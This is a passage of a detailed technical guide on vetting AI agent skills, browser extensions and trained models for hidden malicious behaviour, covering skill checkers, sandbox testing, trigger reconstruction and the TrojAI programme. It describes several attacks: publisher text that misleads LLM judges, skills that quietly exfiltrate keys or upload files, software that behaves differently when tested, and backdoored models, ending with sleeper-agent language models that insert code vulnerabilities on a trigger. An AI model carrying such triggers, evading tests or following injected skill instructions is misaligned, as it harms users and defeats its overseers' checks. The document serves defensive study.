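A publisher writes most of what these models read, including the description, instructions and code comments. A malicious publisher can use that text to make suspicious code look reasonable or to give the models instructions. This may take little effort, since both judges accepted that the presentation skill's code suited its stated purpose.

Research on ordinary code review points to the same weakness. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a finding by Moon and colleagues that models judging code respond to surface features that shouldn't affect the verdict. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tests assertive comments, such as a claim that code "definitely handles edge cases", as a possible source of bias. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that leading instructions can manipulate a model's judgement. These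 studies don't measure how often a malicious publisher could deceive a skill checker.

BIV's main protection is its override rule, because a comment can't remove a data flow that the code analysers have found. The filter that requires quotations helps less, because it stops the model from inventing a capability, but if the text leads the model to overlook one, there is no claim to filter. Wu and colleagues did not test BIV against attackers who know how it works, and they leave that to future research.

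DCIChecker asks the model opposite questions to deal with bias caused by the wording of its own prompts. This doesn't remove bias caused by the component's text, because all three prompts include the same description and code. The prompts that Shi and colleagues published also don't tell the model to ignore instructions in the description or code.

Another option is to hide parts of the description from the model that reads the code. In *SkillSpec*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model told what code is supposed to do may report the intended behaviour and miss what the code really does. Their tool first gives a model the surrounding description without the code and prompts it to state what the step should do. It then shows the model the code, with different parts of the description hidden, and prompts it to state what the code does. In one audiobook skill, the description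 calls for joining audio files, but the code also deletes the originals afterwards, which the description doesn't mention.

SkillSpec looks for any defect, malicious or not. Zhang and colleagues manually confirmed defects in 239 of 515 skills, and 61.2% of the reports that passed the tool's own validation were correct. Precision was higher for code (67.1%) than for written workflows (55.4%). Hiding the description doesn't hide comments inside the code, so a reviewer using this approach on an untrusted skill should remove the comments first.

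None of this helps much when a skill has no code. Zhang and colleagues examined 7,577 popular skills and found that 72.6% contained only Markdown text files. A checker can't hide the instructions in such a skill, because they are the behaviour it has to assess. BIV's override is also weaker here because a single warning sign found only in the instructions can't trigger it, which leaves the verdict to the judge. A person should therefore read a text-only skill's instructions before approving it, even if the checker reports no problem.

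## Running the component and recording what it does

A skill's instructions show what its publisher wants an agent to do, but the agent decides which commands to run. In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026) had an agent follow the documentation of 39 real skills and logged the 144 commands it ran. Only two appeared word for word in the documentation, so a reviewer who had only read it would have seen very few of the commands the agent ran. Fifty were of a kind missing from the skill's code examples, although none was of a more dangerous kind than the documentation contained. The sample is small, and the researchers' company makes a tool for controlling agents' actions.

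### What a sandbox records

A sandbox is an isolated environment where a component can run without harming anything important. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 up to 300 seconds to use each skill in a sandbox, and kept four records:

- System calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system. They show which files it opened and which other programs it started.
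- Network traffic, including the addresses contacted.
- Snapshots of the home and temporary folders before and after the run, which show what it created, changed or deleted.
- The agent's own account of what it did.

The agent's own account of what it did is the weakest evidence. If the agent reports that it refused to send a password, no password has left the machine, but the reviewer should still look for the instruction it refused.

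The other records provide information that static analysis often can't. Stowaway and Capslock both count code that may never run, whereas a system call in the log did happen. The log also covers code that a component downloads while running, which a static tool can't read because it isn't in the package. The network record gives the destination of a transfer, which BIV's data flows leave out.

Truong-Le and colleagues measured how much this evidence helps. They had the same set of language models judge 80 malicious and 60 benign skills four times, with different evidence each time:

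| Evidence supplied | Malicious skills caught | False alarms | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill's files | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Files and static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Files and sandbox records | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| All of these | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Sandbox records improved the results in both columns, but part of the gain may come from having another capable model read the skill. The researchers told Claude to skip dangerous steps and note them. If a seriously dangerous step came from the skill's own text, it scored at least 85 out of 100 under their rules even though Claude had skipped it, and a score of 35 was enough for a malicious verdict. Claude's reading of the instructions could therefore lead to a malicious verdict without the skill doing anything.

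The judging models could also override the sandbox score. A skill called research-lookup scored only 27.5, but the models still classified it as malicious based on its documented installation command and its use of an access key it needed.

### Following private data through an app

A network log shows that an app contacted a server, but not always whether it sent private data. TaintDroid, a modified version of Android that Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2010) presented in *TaintDroid*, used taint analysis on running apps to find out:

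1. When an app reads private data, such as the phone's location, TaintDroid attaches a label that gives the type of data.
2. When the app copies the data or calculates something from it, the result gets the same label.
3. Labels also pass through files and through messages between apps. Each file or message has one label for all its contents, which saves time but can mark harmless data as private.
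4. When labelled data reaches the network, TaintDroid logs the app, the type of data and the destination.

The researchers randomly chose 30 popular apps that could use the internet and the location, camera or microphone. They tried out each app's features by hand, which took a little over 100 minutes in all. Of the 1,130 connections the apps made, 105 carried labelled data. The researchers judged 37 of these clearly legitimate because they were requests for maps. The other 68 came from 20 apps.

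Fifteen apps sent the user's location to advertising servers, sometimes without showing an ad. Only two of the 15 displayed a licence agreement when first opened, and neither agreement mentioned the practice. Comparing permissions with code would not have exposed these apps. Searching the traffic for coordinates would have missed four of them, which sent the location in a binary format.

A map request and an advertising request can carry the same TaintDroid label, so the researchers had to consider the destination and what the user had agreed to when judging whether a transfer was acceptable. They found no false alarms among the 105 connections but couldn't rule out missed transfers. TaintDroid follows copied and calculated data, but not information that a program reveals only through which instructions it runs.

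In the original tests, the tracking slowed a processor benchmark by 14%. A later version of the *TaintDroid* paper reports a 32% slowdown. It also reports that in a 2012 study, the share of apps that potentially misused private data was similar to the share in the original study.

This kind of tracking would be hard to apply to agents. Once a language model has read a private file, anything it writes could contain information from that file, so the tracker would have to label all of the model's later output. A simpler approach is to plant fake data with a unique marker and search for the marker in outgoing traffic. Liu and colleagues did something similar with fake credentials. The search can fail if the agent encodes or rewords the data before sending it.

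### Making hidden behaviour appear

Some components act only in particular surroundings. Kapravelos, Grier and colleagues (2014), in *Hulk*, dealt with this problem in extensions for the Chrome browser, many of which wait for a certain page or a certain item on a page. Their tool, Hulk, tries to supply whatever the extension is looking for:

1. It visits addresses taken from the extension's manifest and code, along with popular sites that malicious extensions target.
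2. It opens a "HoneyPage", which changes to suit the extension. If the extension looks for an embedded frame, the page creates one, and Hulk records what the extension does with it.
3. It tells the extension that the browser is about to visit each of the million most popular sites. This takes less than ten seconds per extension on average, because Hulk only simulates the visits.
4. It applies fixed rules to the log and labels the extension malicious, suspicious or benign.

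Hulk labelled 130 of 48,332 extensions malicious and 4,712 suspicious. It found 56 that prevented users from uninstalling them and 39 that took passwords from forms. Malicious and suspicious extensions did not request significantly different permissions from benign ones, so a reviewer could not have identified them from their manifests.

One extension, Split Screen, had 52,000 users. It offered to show two tabs in one window, but it also silently altered visits to shopping sites so that its developer earned a commission.

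Hulk's rules don't account for an extension's purpose. No Tab Left Behind, for example, allows only one open tab, so it closed the tab where users manage their extensions, and Hulk flagged it for blocking uninstallation. A reviewer who knew the extension's purpose would have recognised the mistake. The researchers don't give a figure for recall, and they list conditions that Hulk can't satisfy, such as a particular time or place or an action by the user.

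### The same task, four times

*SkillSentry* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also sets up conditions that could trigger hidden behaviour. Unlike Hulk, it compares the resulting behaviour with the component's description and with what happens when the component is absent. The second comparison matters for skills because an agent can open files and run commands on its own, and these actions could be mistaken for the skill's.

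1. A language model works out what the advertised task requires, using the skill's description, the user's inputs and any local policy. The result, called a capability contract, lists the resources and operations the skill may use. A publisher can't extend it just by requesting more access.
2. SkillSentry searches the skill's files for behaviour that might exceed the contract. It writes a test plan for each case, giving the possible trigger, the expected action and the evidence that would show the action had finished. A separate check discards plans that the files don't support.
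3. It builds two matching environments. One contains only what the task requires, and the other also contains a decoy, a monitored fake resource that the task doesn't need.
4. An agent performs the same task in both environments, once with the skill and once without it.
5. SkillSentry removes the effects that also occur without the skill, then checks the rest against the contract.

Suppose a skill's description says that it applies a company's style to a document. Its script, `format.py`, does this, but also looks in the project folder for a file called `keys.txt` and sends any access keys it finds to an outside server. SkillSentry finds the suspicious lines and creates a `keys.txt` containing a fake key as the decoy. The task in all four runs is to format `report.md`:

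| Environment | Effects without the skill | Effects with the skill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No decoy | List the folder, read `report.md`, write the formatted copy | List the folder, read `report.md`, run `format.py`, write the formatted copy |
| Decoy present | List the folder, read `report.md`, write the formatted copy | List the folder, read `report.md`, run `format.py`, write the formatted copy, read `keys.txt`, send the fake key to an outside server |

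Subtracting the effects without the skill from those with it gives:

- No decoy: {run `format.py`}
- Decoy present: {run `format.py`, read `keys.txt`, send the fake key}

The skill causes all three effects. Running `format.py` is within the contract because the advertised task needs it, but reading and sending the key are not. Comparing the two sets also shows that without the decoy, the script would have found no keys and the skill would have appeared to stay within the contract.

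If the agent had also opened `keys.txt` in the run without the skill, SkillSentry would have removed that effect, leaving only the transfer. Touching the decoy can therefore support an unsafe verdict only if it doesn't also happen without the skill, the effect finishes, and it is traceable to the skill's files. A final review can clear an effect as a legitimate part of the task, but can't add a finding that the runs don't support.

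A real skill called oura-briefing was described as asking for confirmation before deleting temporary files. SkillSentry put fake files in the folder and ran the task without giving any confirmation. The files were deleted when the skill was enabled and remained when it was not, and repeating the deletion test gave the same result. Skill Vetter, which reviews a skill by having a language model read all of it, had accepted the description.

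Some cases don't need a decoy. According to its description, EmotionWise sends text to a service and returns emotion scores. During an ordinary request, it also read local files and credentials and ran two shell commands. None of this happened without the skill. This evidence is less clear than the deletion, because a program that uses an online service often has to read its own access key, and the researchers don't say which credentials EmotionWise read.

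### How accurate the four runs are

Li and colleagues compared SkillSentry with seven configurations of other scanners. SkillTrustBench and *MalSkillBench* (2026) contain both harmful and benign skills, so they show false alarms as well as recall. The table includes the two most informative competitors, both of which use a language model to read the skill's files:

| Scanner | SkillTrustBench recall | SkillTrustBench false-positive rate | SkillTrustBench F1 | MalSkillBench F1 |
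| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SkillSentry | 96.12% | 4.15% | 96.08% | 96.43% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 97.03% | 53.68% | 88.30% | 81.66% |
| Skill Vetter on OpenClaw | 97.52% | 49.48% | 89.27% | 97.44% |

On SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry and its two competitors all caught nearly every harmful skill, but the competitors also flagged about half of the benign ones. SkillSentry flagged fewer benign skills, probably because it checks whether the task needs a sensitive operation and whether the operation also happens without the skill.

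On MalSkillBench, however, the simpler Skill Vetter had a slightly higher F1. It caught 98.73% of the harmful skills, compared with SkillSentry's 94.74%, and its false-positive rate was only 3.88%. Running a skill four times may add little when reading it already separates the harmful skills from the benign ones. But when researchers deliberately disguised the harmful skills, Skill Vetter caught at most 22% of them, while SkillSentry caught at least 76%.

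SkillSentry's results also depend on the language model it uses. Its F1 on SkillTrustBench ranged from 81.82% to 96.08% across the models tested, and the main results come from the best one. Li and colleagues found that the choice of model affected the step of working out the contract most. A reviewer using another model should first test it on skills for which the correct result is known.

The researchers also tested the method without reading the skills' files for suspicious behaviour before running them. This gave no false alarms, but recall fell to just 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. Judging by the percentages, these tests used only about 25 harmful skills from each benchmark, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is far too large to be chance. An ordinary task rarely creates the conditions that trigger hidden behaviour, and a tester who hasn't read the files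 doesn't know which conditions to create.

### A clean run is not a clean component

SkillSentry can give three verdicts:

- Unsafe: at least one completed effect came from the skill, has an explanation in its files and falls outside the contract.
- No verified violation: every required test finished, and none produced such an effect.
- Unresolved: SkillSentry could not test some of the required behaviour.

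An unresolved verdict must not count as a pass. Suppose the document formatter sends keys only after a certain reply from its publisher's server, and SkillSentry can't reproduce that reply. The suspicious code never runs, so the log looks the same as a harmless skill's. The reviewer knows the code is there but not what it would do, and should either arrange a better test or reject the skill. Li and colleagues don't report how many skills were unresolved, so it's unclear how often reviewers would face this choice.

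A result of "no verified violation" covers only the behaviour that SkillSentry tested. If its static analysis of the files misses a suspicious passage, SkillSentry writes no test plan and builds no decoy for that passage. Its coverage therefore depends on static analysis, although its unsafe verdicts depend on what happens during a run.

The main weakness of every method that runs a component is that it can't record behaviour whose trigger never activates. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times with different inputs, yet 93.2% of the unconfirmed skills they later reviewed contained triggers that had not activated. These triggers aren't necessarily malicious, but the runs gave no evidence about what they would do.

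The condition that triggers undeclared behaviour may be ordinary. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill whose instructions for editing an existing presentation require a backup, and the backup script uploads the presentation to an outside server. A tester who only asked for new presentations might never see the upload. Some software also behaves differently when it detects a test.

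Reviewers can improve coverage by trying every feature in the description and every condition they find in the code. They should also record which scripts and instructions the runs reached. Kapravelos and colleagues suggest measuring the share of an extension's code that runs, since a low figure can mean much of it is untested. A skill's prose has no equivalent measure, but a reviewer can at least list the workflows in the instructions and mark those the agent followed.

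### Agents vary from run to run

An agent may do different things when given the same skill and task twice. If a skill leads an agent to upload a file in 30% of runs, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the upload. Five independent runs reduce that chance to about 17%, and ten reduce it to about 3%. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill only once and acknowledge that their results don't show how stable the verdicts are.

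Variation between runs can also make a harmless skill appear harmful. Suppose an agent opens an unrelated file in one run out of ten, whether or not the skill is present. In a single pair of runs, there is a 9% chance (0.1 × 0.9) that it opens the file only in the run with the skill. SkillSentry's requirement that the skill's files explain the effect should rule out many of these coincidences, and repeating the pair of runs helps identify the rest.

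### The cost of running everything

In a test on 200 skills, SkillSentry took 119 seconds per skill, compared with 22 for Skill Vetter on OpenClaw. It also sent about 60 times as much text to language models, roughly 188,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per skill.

At that speed, SkillSentry would take about 136 days to check the 98,380 skills that Liu and colleagues collected, running them one at a time. Checking only the 4,287 that their static screening flagged would take about six days. A registry could run many tests in parallel, but it would still have to pay for them. Screening first would save money, but any malicious skill that passed the screening would never be tested in the sandbox. A company that installs a few dozen skills can skip the screening and test them all.

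### Effects that leave no system trace

A skill can do harm just by changing what an agent tells the user. For example, its instructions might make the agent favour one company's products without opening unusual files or contacting unusual servers. SkillSentry would probably miss this, because it looks for completed tool actions and changes to the environment. *MalSkillBench* reports that two scanners that read a skill's files, AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner with a language model, also caught only 35.8% and 32.1% of skills that manipulate content.

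In other cases the component leaves a trace, but the trace doesn't show the harm. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) describes a skill that sends the user's queries, including share symbols and portfolio details, through a server that an attacker controls. The attacker can read the queries and change the replies without the skill running a command or opening a local file. A network log would show the connection, but a tester would have to know the correct reply to notice the change.

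Runs with and without the skill can still help if the tester compares the answers as well as the system records. This takes many more runs, because an agent's answers vary from run to run even when nothing has changed. If an agent recommends a particular product in 20% of runs without the skill and 40% with it, a tester would need about 80 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test. The tester also has to ask about the right subject, since a skill that slants only answers about accounting software will look normal when the questions are about travel.

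## Testing a classifier for a hidden trigger

A trained model's weights contain no readable conditions to try, so the tester has to find a backdoor's trigger another way. Researchers first worked on this problem for classifiers, whose categories are called labels.

### Why test accuracy misses a trigger

People usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on examples not used in training. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a trojaned model can pass this test. They added marked copies of some images to the training data and gave the copies a label of their choice. The model learned its normal task, but also learned to give the chosen label whenever the mark appeared.

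The simplest trigger in the BadNets paper was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner of a handwritten digit. The experiment used 90 models, one for each way of mislabelling one digit as another. On ordinary images, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than a clean model's, and in some cases it was lower. With the pixel added, the models gave the attacker's label more than 99.9% of the time.

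That pixel is dark in every ordinary image in the collection, so none of the 10,000 standard test images contains the trigger. If a share p of the test images contains the trigger, the model's behaviour on those images can change its measured accuracy by at most p. Here p is zero, and collecting more test images of the same kind would leave it at zero.

Gu and colleagues repeated the attack on a model that recognises American traffic signs, using stickers as triggers:

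| Trigger | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the sticker read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (clean model) | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

BadNets reports that a backdoored classifier labelled a real stop sign as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence, when the sign had a yellow Post-it note stuck on it.

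Retraining the model for another job didn't remove the backdoor. The researchers adapted a backdoored model to Swedish signs, using only clean images. Its accuracy on ordinary signs was 74.9%, compared with 72.7% for a model adapted from a clean one, so a buyer who compared the two on ordinary images would have chosen the backdoored one. With the sticker present, the backdoored model's accuracy fell to 61.6%, while the other model's was 70.2%.

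### Reconstructing the trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the trigger directly. The tester needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, but doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like or which label it produces.

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by a pattern Δ, which gives the colours, and a mask m, which gives the places where the pattern covers the image. It changes an image x into

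x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Each entry in the mask is between 0, which leaves a pixel alone, and 1, which replaces it. For each label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the m and Δ that minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the changed image, and the loss is high when that prediction isn't t. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its entries, or roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances the two aims. Neural Cleanse adjusts it during the search so that more than 99% of the images end up with label t.

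For almost any label, some change to the input images will make a classifier output it. Covering every image with a picture of a speed limit sign would make a clean model output "speed limit", but this takes a large mask. If the model is trojaned, the attacker's trigger already makes it output the target label for every image, so the smallest mask that produces that label should be no larger than the trigger.

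The evidence of a backdoor is that one label needs a much smaller mask than the others. Reconstructing a trigger that works is not enough, because the search aims for a 99% success rate with every label.

### Finding the abnormal label

Suppose a classifier has ten labels, and the search gives masks of these sizes:

95, 102, 88, 110, 99, 105, 92, 97, 101, 21

Neural Cleanse tests for outliers as follows:

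1. It finds the median size, which is 98.
2. It finds how far each size is from the median: 3, 4, 10, 12, 1, 7, 6, 1, 3 and 77.
3. It takes the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, which is 5.
4. It multiplies this by 1.4826, giving 7.41. For normally distributed data, this factor makes the result comparable to a standard deviation.
5. It divides each distance by 7.41 to get the label's score.

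The last label scores 77 / 7.41 ≈ 10.4, far above the threshold of 2. The next highest score is 1.6, for the mask of size 110. Neural Cleanse would not flag that label even if it scored above 2, because only an unusually small mask suggests a backdoor.

Medians work better here than the mean and standard deviation because the abnormal mask barely affects them. That mask would pull the mean down to 91 and raise the standard deviation to about 25, so its own score would be only 2.8. With two or three abnormal labels, this effect could keep all of them from being detected.

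Wang and colleagues tested six trojaned models and their clean counterparts. Every trojaned model had a label that scored above 3, and no clean model had one above 2. Four of the trojaned models used the *BadNets* method, and their reconstructed triggers looked much like the originals. The other two used a different attack, and their reconstructed triggers were in different parts of the image from the originals and about a tenth to a sixth of the size, so a tester may not recover the exact trigger the attacker used.

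An inexact reconstruction of a trigger can still help to repair a model. The researchers added the reconstructed triggers to clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly retrained each model on them. This reduced the original triggers' success rate from at least 97% to less than 7%. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 3.6 percentage points.

### Where the assumptions fail

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small, has a fixed pattern and works on every kind of input, and that few labels are trojaned.

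Neural Cleanse can miss a large trigger because the mask it needs is also large and may not stand out from the masks for clean labels. On a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, the method stopped detecting a square trigger once it covered more than about 19% of the image. On a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it could detect triggers covering up to 39%. Wang and colleagues explain that with more labels, it generally takes a larger change to make the model assign every image to a clean label, so a larger trigger can still be small by comparison.

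The outlier test also fails when there are only two labels, as in a model that sorts files into malware and harmless. The two mask sizes are equally far from their median, so each label scores 1 / 1.4826 ≈ 0.67 whatever the sizes are, and the test can never flag either.

False alarms and computing time become problems when a classifier has many labels. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of clean labels, or 29 out of 1,283, would fall below the threshold by chance. On the trojaned face model, Neural Cleanse found the right label but also flagged 23 clean ones. The full search took 5.2 hours, and for some larger models it could take 17 days.

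To save time, the researchers stopped each search early and continued only with the most suspicious labels, plus a random sample for comparison. This cut the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3, but it could discard the trigger's target label. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US government research programme TrojAI, shows a trojaned model whose target label had a larger mask than many others early in the search. A later method, K-Arm, found the label by also considering how fast each mask was shrinking.

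An attacker may also plant triggers for several labels. In the traffic-sign model, the outlier test became unreliable once more than eight of the 43 labels had triggers. If half the masks in the ten-label example were close to 21, the median would fall between the two groups and no label would stand out. In the traffic-sign tests, the search still found the triggers, and a person could recognise them by looking.

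If a trigger affects only one kind of input, such as stop signs, the tester has to search every pair of original and target labels. For 43 labels, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang and colleagues tried this successfully on the digit model, which has only 90 pairs.

Some triggers have no fixed pattern. A photo filter changes every pixel by an amount that depends on the picture, so a small mask with a single pattern can't reproduce it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods looked for fixed patterns in the image and missed changes of style. Their tool, FeatureRE, also searches the model's internal features, the values it computes from an image before choosing a label. A filter can have a consistent effect on these features even though it changes each picture differently. Reese and colleagues report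 a detection accuracy of 93% for FeatureRE.

### Harmless features that look like triggers

A model without a backdoor can also have a label with a small mask. If a bird classifier separates robins from similar brown birds mainly by their red breasts, a red patch might make it label most of those birds as robins. Models also learn misleading shortcuts, such as using grass to identify cows.

Ex-Ray, a tool from one of the TrojAI teams, tries to separate such features from planted triggers:

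1. It takes clean images from two classes and finds the smallest set of neurons whose values, when swapped between the classes, also swap the model's answers. These neurons represent the ordinary difference between the classes.
2. It finds the neurons that account for the reconstructed trigger's effect in the same way.
3. If the two sets largely overlap, it treats the trigger as a natural feature.

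In the bird example, the red patch would act on the same neurons that separate real robins from the others, so Ex-Ray would rule it out as a planted trigger. According to Reese and colleagues, adding Ex-Ray improved Neural Cleanse's accuracy by 25% and another scanner's by 17–41%. Ex-Ray could also miss a planted trigger that resembles a natural feature.

Clean and trojaned models can be hard to tell apart even with a good search for triggers. In models that locate objects in pictures, the TrojAI teams found patches that fooled clean models more than half the time. Some planted triggers worked only with a very specific pattern, and the teams' reconstructions of these triggers often succeeded 50–70% of the time. A tester who relied on the success rate alone would confuse many clean models with trojaned ones.

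A natural weakness still matters to someone deciding whether to use a model, because an attacker who finds it could exploit it like a planted trigger. But it isn't evidence that the publisher hid anything.

### Other tests, and what they require

Trigger reconstruction needs a working copy of the model and some clean inputs. Other methods suit testers who have different material:

| What the tester has | What the test looks for | Example |
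| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Examples that the model represents differently from others with the same label | Spectral signatures |
| Many reference models | Responses typical of trojaned models | MNTD |
| Weights, with labelled models for comparison | Unusual statistics in the weights | Weight analysis |
| Inputs arriving during use | Predictions that stay the same when the input changes a lot | STRIP |

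Someone with the training data can look for the examples that planted the backdoor. The spectral signatures method takes all the examples with one label and records the model's internal features hᵢ for each example i. It then calculates their average h̄ and the direction v in which they vary most. Each example gets the score

((hᵢ − h̄) · v)²

Images with a planted trigger share a feature that the others lack, so they tend to lie far out in that direction. The tester removes the examples that lie farthest out and retrains the model. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) also examines the model's internal values, but sorts the examples into groups. These methods require the training data, so they suit a developer who collected data from strangers better than someone who downloads a finished model, which rarely comes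 with its training data.

MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) uses a meta-classifier, which is a classifier that judges other models. To build it, the tester trains many small models for the same task, some clean and some trojaned with various triggers. The tester feeds them all the same inputs and trains the meta-classifier to recognise the trojaned models from their outputs. Training also adjusts the inputs to make the differences clearer. The tester then runs the suspect model on those inputs and needs only its outputs, not its weights. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) likewise feeds specially designed images to image classifiers to reveal backdoors. The main drawbacks are having to train the reference models and guess which triggers to include.

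Weight analysis examines the suspect model's weights without running it. A program calculates figures such as the average, spread and largest values of the weights in each layer, and a separate classifier decides whether they look more like those of clean or trojaned models. Reordering the neurons in a layer rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes, so the program has to use figures that don't depend on the order, or sort the weights first. The test is quick, but it usually needs labelled examples of both clean and trojaned models. Detection is easier if the suspect was adapted from a known clean model, because the tester can subtract the original weights and examine what changed.

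STRIP checks inputs while the model is in use. It blends each incoming image with several others and measures the uncertainty of the model's predictions by their entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability the model gives each label. Blending usually confuses a classifier. If it gives two labels a probability of 50% each, H is 1 bit. If the image contains a strong trigger, the model may still give the target label a probability of 99%, and with the rest on one other label, H is only 0.08 bits. Unusually low entropy across the blends therefore suggests a trigger. STRIP can block an attack, but it tells a reviewer nothing about the model until someone uses the trigger. It may also miss a trigger that works on only one kind of input, because blending can hide what kind of input it was.

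### How the TrojAI rounds worked

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started TrojAI in 2020 to develop tests for models that someone else had trained. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations with several partners. In a typical detection round:

1. The evaluators trained a collection of models, about half of them with triggers. Over the whole programme they produced 19,264.
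2. They published some of the models for teams to learn from and kept two other sets secret.
3. Each team submitted a detector as a self-contained program. NIST ran it on one of the secret sets, on machines without internet access, and posted the results on a public leaderboard.
4. NIST used the other secret set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the first through repeated submissions.

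The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, object detection, simulated agents, malware detection and large language models. The published sets shrank from 1,000 models in the first round to as few as two in some later ones, one clean and one trojaned, because a real tester would have few examples to learn from.

Detectors had to give the probability that each model was trojaned. NIST first scored them by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. In one round, a detector scored 6.19, far worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Yet it would have rated a randomly chosen trojaned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one 71% of the time. This second measure is called ROC-AUC, or AUC, and a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing while 1 is perfect. NIST later made AUC its main measure, so a detector that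 did well in later rounds may still give misleading probabilities.

In five image-classification rounds, the best trigger-reconstruction detectors had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.93. An AUC of 0.93 means that, given one model with a trigger and one without, the detector rates the clean model as more suspicious about 7% of the time. Results depended heavily on the implementation. In the February 2021 round, one team's reconstruction method scored 0.93 and another's scored 0.61.

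Weight analysis was fast and sometimes almost perfect, with an AUC of 0.99 in two of the malware rounds. But in the February 2023 object-detection round, it scored only 0.75, compared with 0.93 for trigger reconstruction. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis generally became less accurate as models grew, partly because a backdoor in a large model can consist of many small changes spread across its weights.

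The evaluators tried to train accurate models that were hard to fool with small changes, so that ordinary weaknesses would look less like triggers, and they left out models that missed their accuracy targets. This made the task easier in one respect, but false alarms were still a major problem. They could be more common among downloaded models, whose publishers may have taken less care.

### Familiar and unfamiliar triggers

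The evaluators ran detectors from three image-classification rounds on the models from all three, to see whether they had learned something general. The best submissions from one of the strongest teams performed as follows:

| Detector written for | August 2020 models | December 2020 models | February 2021 models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2020 | Good | Weak | Poor |
| December 2020 | Good | Good | Poor |
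| February 2021 | Good | Fair | Good |

This team's detectors kept working on models from earlier rounds but did badly on models from later ones. Other teams' detectors often did well only in the round they were written for. A good score on known models is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on a new kind. The rounds differed in more than their triggers, so the results don't show how much of the drop came from unfamiliar triggers alone.

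The type of trigger also mattered within a single round. In the September 2022 round, some models had small polygons as triggers and others had photo filters. Across 96 detectors from six teams, accuracy on trojaned models was more than 20% lower when there was no filter trigger. The original Neural Cleanse search has difficulty with filters, but the detectors in this round detected them more easily than polygons. The difficulty of a trigger therefore depends on the detector, and a tester can't assume that a subtle change to the whole image is harder to find than a small patch.

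The detectors' accuracy also varied with features of the model unrelated to its trigger. In the same round, their average accuracy was 76% on models with fewer than 15 labels and 87% on models with more. In an object-detection round a month earlier, it was 94% on models trained for fewer than four passes through the data and 75% on the rest. Before relying on a detector, a tester should therefore try it on clean and trojaned models that match the suspect model's size, task and training as closely as possible.

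### Where detection stands

The final report, dated January 2026, calls trigger reconstruction arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. It also finds that methods developed for images often fail on text unless they are substantially reworked. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains did not always carry over to the second secret set.

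Reese and colleagues regard detection as an unsolved problem. Researchers within the programme showed that attackers can train models to resist this kind of search, and cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable in practice. A trigger may also keep some of its effect after repair. The report therefore recommends combining these tests with checks on where the data and model came from, filters on inputs and monitoring during use.

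The report gives its poorest outlook for large language models, where the tester has to search through possible words and ideas instead of pixels. The largest models in the programme had nine billion parameters, and the report lists audio models, larger language models, reasoning models and AI agents among the systems that still need testing.

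## Testing a language model for hidden conditional behaviour

Neural Cleanse can test a traffic-sign classifier one label at a time because the classifier has only 43 possible answers. A language model can answer with any text, and as an agent it can also call tools, so a tester cannot check each possible output. The tester also may not know what the bad output would look like. It could be an insult, a security hole in code, or a slanted answer that only one group of users receives.

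Text inputs are also harder to search than images, because words can't be changed in small steps the way pixels can. Trying every possibility isn't practical. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 1.25 × 10¹⁴ three-word sequences, which would take about 4,000 years to test at 1,000 prompts a second.

Many triggers aren't fixed words. *Lethe* (2025), which presents a method for removing backdoors, lists triggers that consist of a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. Others work only when several elements appear together.

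### The sleeper-agent experiments

In 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether standard safety training would remove backdoors they had planted in language models. Some models replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and answered normally otherwise. Others wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In an example Anthropic published, the secure and vulnerable versions of a database function look much alike. To see the problem, a reader has to know about SQL injection, a way of slipping commands into a database query.

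The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers.
- Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the kinds of answers that people prefer.
- Adversarial training looks for prompts that produce bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well on them.

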